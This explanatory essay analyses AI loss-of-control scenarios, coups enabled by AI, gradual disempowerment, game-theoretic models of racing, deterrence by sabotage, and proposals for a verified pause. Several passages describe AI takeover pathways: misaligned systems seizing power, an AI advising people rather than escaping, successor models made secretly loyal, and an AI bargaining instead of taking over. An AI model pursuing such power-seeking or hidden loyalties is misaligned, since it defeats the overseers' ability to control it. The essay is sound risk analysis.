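In the third scenario, AI systems design their own successors and people mostly check the work. Anthropic is least certain about alignment here. The systems might solve alignment themselves, or be wise enough to stop if they couldn't. Otherwise, the compounding misalignment that Anthropic warns of could end in a loss of control.

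Anthropic gives no probabilities for the three, so nobody can put them directly into the equation. The line between the second and the third is also hard to draw in practice. If researchers approve results they can no longer assess, they still formally judge the work, but the systems in effect choose what happens next. A company could cross that line without a new model or technical breakthrough, just because its staff had stopped keeping up.

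### When a few people control the systems

Controlling AI doesn't guarantee a good outcome. *AI National Security Scenarios* lists three separate dangers: tyranny by a single actor who controls AI, the gradual displacement of people from decisions, and loss of control to a superintelligence. The first two could be catastrophic even if every AI system follows its instructions, so a forecast that covers only the third would omit them.

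Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, by Tom Davidson and colleagues, examines how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. The most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects. Today, even a dictator needs soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government, and they can refuse. If AI systems could do their jobs, the plotters would no longer need their cooperation.

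A plot is much harder to keep secret when it needs many people. If each person who joins has a 5% chance of exposing it, a plot that needs fifty people stays secret only about 8% of the time, while one that needs three stays secret about 86% of the time.

Davidson and colleagues identify three risk factors for a coup. Institutional leaders could make an AI workforce loyal only to themselves. Somebody could give AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect. And a few people could have exclusive access to the capabilities most useful in a coup, such as designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers.

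*AI 2027* describes how secret loyalty might spread. A chief executive orders the company's AI systems to make the next generation secretly obedient to him, an order that might not even be illegal. That generation then makes its successor secretly obedient to him too. The government buys the systems to run its offices and military drones. Once the drones are stronger than the human army, it no longer matters what the soldiers are willing to fight for.

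The main objection is that developers who can make a system loyal to one person can probably also make it loyal to the law. They could train AI researchers to refuse any secret change to a successor's goals, and test whether military systems would help with a coup. They could also give rival groups access to the same capabilities. In the slowdown ending, every member of the committee can read the others' conversations with the AI, which makes it harder for some of them to plot against the rest.

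These safeguards seem feasible, but some of the people who would have to adopt them might gain from leaving them out. A capability jump would make this worse. If AI research is moving at many times its normal speed, a group with a two-month lead could have far better advice and weapons than anyone trying to stop it.

Some measures that help people keep control of AI also make a coup easier. In the slowdown ending, the American government takes computing power from OpenBrain's competitors and raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI chips from 20% to 50%. This gives the safety effort more resources, but it also leaves a committee of perhaps ten to twenty people with power over everyone else. The story ends well because the committee mostly uses that power well. Rodriguez and Cox describe the scenario's two outcomes as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power, and the second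 description is fair even though it refers to the hopeful ending.

### When institutions stop depending on people

Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), argue that people could lose their influence even if nobody seized power. Companies serve people partly because they need workers and customers, and governments do so partly because they need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that treats its people badly enough may face strikes, unpaid taxes or a mutiny. If AI could do all the work, these threats would be much weaker.

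The process could begin when a company replaces its staff with AI because its competitors have done so. Tax revenue from wages would fall, and the government would come to rely on a few highly automated industries. Those industries would lobby for rules that suit automated production, and the government would have less reason to resist because it would no longer depend on the voters who would suffer. The new rules would make it easier for other companies to replace their staff. The drifting economy described earlier, in which every company can stop its own AI but the government can't influence wages or employment, would be one stage.

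States that rely on oil revenue are a partial precedent. Some have treated their citizens poorly, since that revenue doesn't depend on whether people are content. But Norway has a lot of oil and is still a generous democracy, so poor treatment isn't inevitable.

One objection is that people would still have votes and property, and could have excellent AI advisers. Advisers aligned with their users would warn them early and help them organise. But knowing about a collective problem isn't enough to solve it. A shopkeeper whose AI explains that automation is weakening ordinary voters still has to compete with the automated shop next door. Laws could restrain both shops, and governments have often passed laws to solve such problems.

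The objection is therefore strongest if people act while others still need their labour, and a capability jump would shorten that period. Anthropic points out that self-improving AI would not immediately change how industry and society work, so people might have longer than the speed of research suggests. But even if progress is slow, companies could go on replacing people for decades with systems that had stopped improving, so a forecaster can't dismiss this catastrophe just because a jump is unlikely.

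### Losing control without a catastrophe

The probability of failure given a jump also includes a judgement about how often a loss of control would end badly. One forecaster might think that people would lose control in half of all jumps, always with catastrophic results. Another might expect them to lose control in every jump but think that half of these losses would be tolerable. Both would put the chance of failure given a jump at 50%, and in the earlier illustration both would arrive at 22%. The first has much more reason to work on keeping control, and the second might put more effort into making a loss of control survivable.

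Bargaining would be one way to survive. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, China's superintelligence is misaligned but weaker than the American one, and it agrees to cooperate in return for some resources in deep space. In the later scenario with more competitors, Agent-4 considers a deal with people as an alternative to taking over.

Whether a system would accept a deal to cooperate depends on what it wants and how likely a takeover is to succeed. Suppose it values resources in proportion to their quantity and would get nothing if a takeover failed. It should then accept any guaranteed share larger than its chance of success. If that chance is 10%, people could secure its cooperation by offering slightly more than a tenth of the resources at stake. If a capability jump raises the chance to 90%, they would have to offer more than nine-tenths. A system that wanted only something modest,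 such as enough computing power to keep running, could be satisfied with much less.

Both sides would also have to keep their promises. People might cancel the deal once they felt safe, and the system might break it once it was stronger. In *AI 2027*, the more powerful American AI gives the Chinese system a reason to keep its word. People who had already lost control of every advanced system would have no powerful AI on their side, so the prospects for a deal seem much better before a jump than after one.

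A system that no longer needed to bargain might still leave people alone. Lifland told AXRP that he and his co-authors aren't confident a misaligned AI would kill everyone, although it does so in their race ending. Sparing people might take very little of the system's resources. But their survival would depend on its choice, and they could do nothing if it changed its mind. Some forecasters would call that a catastrophe and others wouldn't, so their estimates of the risk of catastrophe can differ more than their expectations of what will happen.

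Capability may also take time to turn into power. An AI that designs a factory still has to get it built, and even in the race ending, about two years pass between superintelligence and the takeover. During that time, the AI directs people to build robots, and the robots build more robots, until the machines can run their own industry. Anthropic notes that more intelligence can't reveal the effects of taking a drug for decades until those decades have passed. The superforecasters in METR's survey cited physical barriers like these as a reason to doubt that AGI would quickly cause a disaster.

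This is a good argument against expecting extinction within days of a breakthrough. It is less reassuring about control, because an AI system can gain influence without building anything. It can advise people who already have factories and armies, which Lifland considers a better strategy than escaping. The delay would also help only if people used it to take back control. In the race ending they don't try, because the systems seem loyal and a rival country is building just as fast.

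### Malfunctions in a dependent society

Stix and colleagues expect a "state of vulnerability" in which a malfunction could be enough to cause a loss of control. Solving alignment would not end this state, because even aligned systems can malfunction.

In one hypothetical case, aligned AI systems run a country's electricity, water and hospitals. A faulty update makes the electricity system misread its sensors, and it cuts the power to protect equipment that isn't in danger. The water system loses power and the hospitals lose water. None of the systems has a harmful goal. The system with the best knowledge of the grid has failed, and the last engineers who knew how to run the grid by hand retired years ago.

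Nobody can guarantee that such malfunctions won't happen, so Stix and colleagues conclude that society is highly likely to face a threat of losing control at some point.

They don't estimate a probability, but a small yearly risk builds up over time, just as a small risk at each handover does. A 1% chance of a serious malfunction each year means about a 63% chance of at least one over a century.

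However, people may contain a threat of losing control before it becomes a catastrophe, and the chance need not stay at 1%. Flying became much safer as engineers learned from crashes. But learning from accidents works only if people survive the early ones and the technology stays similar enough for the lessons to apply. A capability jump could change the technology too much for that, even if every new system were aligned.

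Stix and colleagues recommend testing, monitoring, limits on what systems can affect, rules for where people may use AI, and emergency plans that are easy to put into action. In the imagined country, that might mean keeping manual controls for the grid and training people to use them, at a cost that would look wasteful in any year without a breakdown.

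## How beliefs about control change the case for racing or slowing down

Developers and governments influence how fast a capability jump happens by choosing whether to race for more capable AI or slow down. Each bases that choice on its own estimate of whether the winner would keep control of its AI. The estimate may be wrong, and rivals may not share it.

### A race between two developers

Suppose two developers can each race to build a superintelligence or pause. Each gets 10 if it wins and keeps control, and −5 if its rival does. If either loses control, both get −100. If both pause, both get 0, and if both race, each wins half the time.

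Let *p* be the chance that the winner keeps control. A developer's expected payoffs are then:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Race** | 10*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 110*p* − 100 | 2.5*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 102.5*p* − 100 |
| **Pause** | 0 | −5*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 95*p* − 100 |

The 2.5 is the average of 10 and −5. Racing against a pausing rival is better than pausing only if *p* is above 100/110, or 0.909. A mutual race is better than a mutual pause only if *p* is above 100/102.5, or 0.976. But if the rival is already racing, racing is always better than pausing, by 7.5*p*. The rival exposes both developers to a loss of control anyway, so pausing would give up the chance of winning without making the developer any safer.

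The developers therefore face a different game depending on how likely control is:

| Chance of control | Race while rival pauses | Both race | Pause while rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | −12 | −18 | −24 |
| 0.95 | 4.5 | −2.6 | −9.8 |
| 0.99 | 8.9 | 1.5 | −6.0 |

At 0.99, each developer should race whatever the other does, and both prefer the race to a pause. At 0.95, each should still race whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had paused, which is a prisoner's dilemma. At 0.80, each does best by copying the other, so a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable because neither developer gains by switching alone.

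Below 0.909, the decision depends on trust. A developer should pause if it thinks the chance that its rival will also pause is above

$$\frac{7.5p}{100 - 102.5p}$$

This is 8% if *p* is 0.5, 33% if *p* is 0.8 and 87% if *p* is 0.9. The more confident developers are about control, the more they need to trust each other before pausing makes sense.

One optimist can be enough to start a race. If one developer puts *p* at 0.95 and the other puts it at 0.80, the optimist will race whatever the other does. The pessimist, knowing this, will race too, because it expects −18 from racing and −24 from pausing. If each of five developers has an independent 20% chance of being that optimistic, there is a 67% chance that at least one will be.

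### How the thresholds depend on the payoffs

The payoffs are invented, and changing them can move the thresholds a long way:

| Payoffs | Racing against a pausing rival pays above | A mutual race beats a mutual pause above |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.909 | 0.976 |
| Winning is worth 50 | 0.667 | 0.816 |
| Loss of control costs 20 | 0.667 | 0.889 |
| Loss of control costs 1,000 | 0.990 | 0.998 |
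| A rival's win costs 50 | 0.909 | Never |

Fear of a rival's victory, included in the last row, makes being left behind much worse but doesn't increase the gain from breaking a pause. When *p* is 0.8, a developer therefore needs to be 67% sure that its rival will pause, instead of 33%, before pausing itself.

Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set a far stricter threshold. He would accept at most a three-in-a-million risk of igniting the atmosphere, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). A developer would apply the same threshold to losing control only if it thought that outcome was about 330,000 times as bad as winning is good. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that in a race between states, officials might accept a double-digit risk if the alternative was losing.

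Amodei, who is himself in the race, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) report in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. That estimate covers more than loss of control. If it were all loss of control, *p* would be between 0.75 and 0.90, and with the original payoffs nobody should race against a rival that had paused. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, has indicated that he takes part because superintelligence would arrive without him. In the example, that is a good reason to race at any value of *p* above zero, provided the others won't stop.

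### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model

The example treats *p* as fixed, but developers who are racing may take less care over safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams trade safety for speed. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

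A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose there are two teams, with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. If both start with full safety, each wins half the time. A team that cuts its safety to 0.9 raises its chance of winning to about 0.55, but its AI works only 90% of the time, so its expected payoff falls slightly, from 0.5 to 0.49. Neither team therefore reduces its safety, and the risk of disaster is zero.

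If each team knows both teams' capabilities, the leader has a reason to reduce its safety. Suppose it leads by 0.4 and keeps its safety at 0.9. Its rival could overtake it by cutting safety to just under 0.5, and would prefer a nearly even chance of success to none. The leader prevents this by lowering its own safety to *s* = 0.4/*e*, the level at which overtaking is no longer worthwhile. If *e* is 1, the chance of disaster is then 60%. A leader twice as far ahead could maintain twice as much safety.

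Averaged over all possible capabilities, with *μ* at 2, the model gives these risks of disaster:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.14 | 0% | 11% | 7% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance is always safest, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. The third row, which uses the enmity implied by the payoffs in the two-developer example, shows that publishing everyone's capabilities can be safer than letting each team know only its own. When teams don't much mind losing, a weak team that can see it is far behind has little reason to take risks.

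In the model, teams have no option to pause, and safety only slows them down. A commenter on *AI arms race* objects that teams would need some safety to build an AI that works in the real world. The objection holds for faults that customers notice, such as an agent deleting their files. But a team would still save time by neglecting faults that appear only in rare situations or in systems more capable than any on sale.

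### Whether the winner would gain anything

Aguirre argues in *Control Inversion* that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating. He thinks that as AI becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous, it will increasingly "absorb power" rather than give it to its owner as a tool does. In his view, the first developer to build a superintelligence would not control it for long, if at all, so winning the race would only determine who released it.

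If Aguirre is right, *p* is close to zero, and so is the advantage of racing when a rival is racing. A government that accepted his argument would have no reason to join a race, even one it couldn't stop. It would have a strong reason to convince its rivals of the argument, because their racing would endanger it as much as its own would.

His conclusion depends on the claim that people can't control a superintelligence, which nobody has proved. Even if the claim is true, a system somewhat short of superintelligence might be controllable and still give a government much better weapons or a much richer economy. Governments could therefore rationally plan to race most of the way to superintelligence and then stop. But nobody knows where the last safe point is, and a rapid jump in capability could carry a developer past it between two tests.

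A developer might also accept losing control of a system whose goals matched the developer's. If half of all losses of control were harmless, the average harm would be 50 instead of 100, and racing against a pausing rival would be worthwhile when the probability of keeping control was above 0.833. Aguirre's argument is therefore most persuasive to people who doubt both control and alignment.

### Deterrence by sabotage

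Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a government has reason to stop a rival's AI project whether or not the rival can control its AI. A rival that loses control endangers everyone, and one that keeps it may be able to dominate everyone else. They therefore expect governments to threaten sabotage, from covert interference with training runs to physical attacks on data centres.

They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and say the leading AI powers are already in this position. To keep it stable, they recommend that governments tell each other in advance what would trigger each level of response, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of what happens inside them.

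Deterrence could work even on a government that was certain it could control its AI, and so would be unmoved by warnings about losing control. Suppose a rival has probability *k* of wrecking the project, which would leave the government with −5. If *p* is 1, racing is worth 10(1 − *k*) − 5*k*, or 10 − 15*k*, which is negative if *k* is above two-thirds.

The main objection is that a rival has to find the project in time. Anthropic notes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. A rapid jump would make timely detection even harder. If intelligence agencies need three months to confirm what a rival is doing and the decisive progress takes six weeks, *k* could be close to zero during those weeks.

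It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. A nuclear launch is a distinct event, but a company's research can become more automated every week without an obvious moment when it becomes a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues say that setting these thresholds is a problem with no purely technical solution. *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* points out that a country facing a rival's superintelligence wouldn't know what it was up against. That uncertainty could tempt a government to strike early, and its rival might treat an attack on its data centres as the start of a war.

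### Spending a lead on safety

A careful developer could instead try to get ahead and use its lead to make its systems safe. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a larger lead lets the leader develop more safely. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that a leading company can pull its rivals towards better practices. When somebody joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies usually become more interested in the practice after a few such messages.

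Amodei also says that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first. In the two-developer example, this amounts to setting the loss from a rival's controlled win much higher than 5.

A lead is useful only if it lasts long enough to complete the safety work. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Suppose the risk of losing control is now 20% and safety research halves it every year. Six months of research would reduce the risk to 14%. Research would have to halve the risk about every five months to get it below 9.1% in that time, the level at which racing against a pausing rival becomes worthwhile.

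Taking the lead also has a drawback, because it makes everyone else hurry. Amodei acknowledges this tension and says Anthropic has handled it imperfectly. Every developer can also believe it is the careful one. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left OpenAI for Anthropic, quit the industry in September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026).

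Hendrycks and colleagues object to the government version of this strategy, in which the United States would gather its best researchers and chips in one secret project. Satellites could easily spot the site, and China would be unlikely to wait quietly for the result. A large share of the researchers would also have to be Chinese nationals.

### What a verifiable pause would need

If *p* is below 0.909, two developers that trust each other can keep a pause going without penalties, so inspectors would only have to show each side that the other had stopped. Above 0.909, a developer gains by cheating even if it knows its rival has stopped, so an agreement would need penalties as well as inspectors.

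In *When AI builds itself*, published in June, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It set out what that would require:

- Several well-funded developers in more than one country would have to agree to stop under the same conditions.
- Each would need a way to check that the others had really stopped and that nobody was using the pause to jump ahead in secret.
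- The agreement would have to specify what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that rivals can verify an agreement about complex technology. But it adds that such arrangements took decades to build and that AI developers don't have that long.

Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), have drafted a full agreement. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model:

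| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> | No approval needed |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Prohibited |

These limits are strict enough that nobody could train a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train. People could keep using existing models.

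To enforce the limits, governments would track down existing AI chips and follow new ones from the factory. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility open to inspectors. Governments would use power consumption, supply records and whistleblowers to look for hidden chips. If a country broke the agreement, the others could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, disrupt its project, which is much the same threat that deterrence relies on.

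Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* notes that frontier AI's dependence on massive computing infrastructure makes a slowdown harder to monitor. Scher and colleagues take the opposite view, that verification is practical because developers need thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Both seem partly right. Large data centres are hard to hide, but detecting them is much easier than telling from outside whether their chips are training a new model or running an old one, so Scher and colleagues' draft would send inspectors inside.

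Limits on chips alone would weaken with time. The number of operations needed to reach a given capability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, a run of 10<sup>22</sup> operations, which needs no approval, could match a 10<sup>24</sup> run today after a little over four years. The draft therefore also restricts research that would make general AI more capable. Scher and colleagues dislike this restriction but think it necessary. They believe governments could check compliance through interviews and intelligence gathering, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research.

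Scher and colleagues accept that their plan could help authoritarian governments, since it would centralise chips and track researchers, but argue that the present course is worse because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology ever built. The plan's larger problem is political. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that armed forces would give up the capabilities they most want, and think governments would ignore a treaty with no threat of force behind it. Scher and colleagues concede that no government yet has the will to sign their draft, and propose starting with smaller steps that build trust.

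Inspection could also add to the danger, because in Armstrong and colleagues' model, information about rivals can make a race more dangerous. Inspectors could reduce this problem by reporting only whether a developer had kept to the limits, not how capable its models were. Complete secrecy isn't a good alternative because, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, it makes trust harder to build.

### The slowdown calls of autumn 2026

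In September, several industry leaders said publicly that AI development should slow down. They included OpenAI's chief scientist, according to Cawley's *'No one is prepared for the consequences'* (2026). Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on 12 September, and Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* reported support from Musk and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI.

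Amodei's first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet. In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. But he now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

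His plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

At the United Nations later that month, world leaders also called for restraint. Aguirre welcomed their calls in *Statement: World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026), but wanted practical solutions to follow. In CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026), an expert said that slowing the race could be even harder than negotiating Cold War nuclear treaties.

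Others questioned Anthropic's motives or its assessment of the danger. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the company had reportedly filed to go public, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion, only days before its call in June. The Council on Foreign Relations argued in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* that the company had understated the risks and the obstacles to controlling them. A commercial motive is a good reason for rivals to ask for inspections before they believe a promise to slow down, though it wouldn't make the warning false.

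On 30 November, Amodei proposed laws that would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

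The next day, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, published estimates of how much time these measures would gain. Even on the generous assumption that the longer wait applied to every small improvement from January 2027, it would gain only months:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research |
|---|---|
| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months |
| 14-day wait, if Anthropic keeps it throughout | About 2 weeks |

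He expects the six-week pretraining delay to hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. These figures are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and he thinks the last figure is slightly too low.

Lifland supports the waiting period but wants a longer one. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so he believes an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume research, but as slowly as the United States could without losing the race.

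Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risk very small, and Lifland reads him as believing that a domestic slowdown would probably be enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism without arguing for it. If a year or two of safety work is enough, the United States might be able to do much of it without China's agreement, but a six-month lead would cover only a twentieth of the work if it takes ten years.
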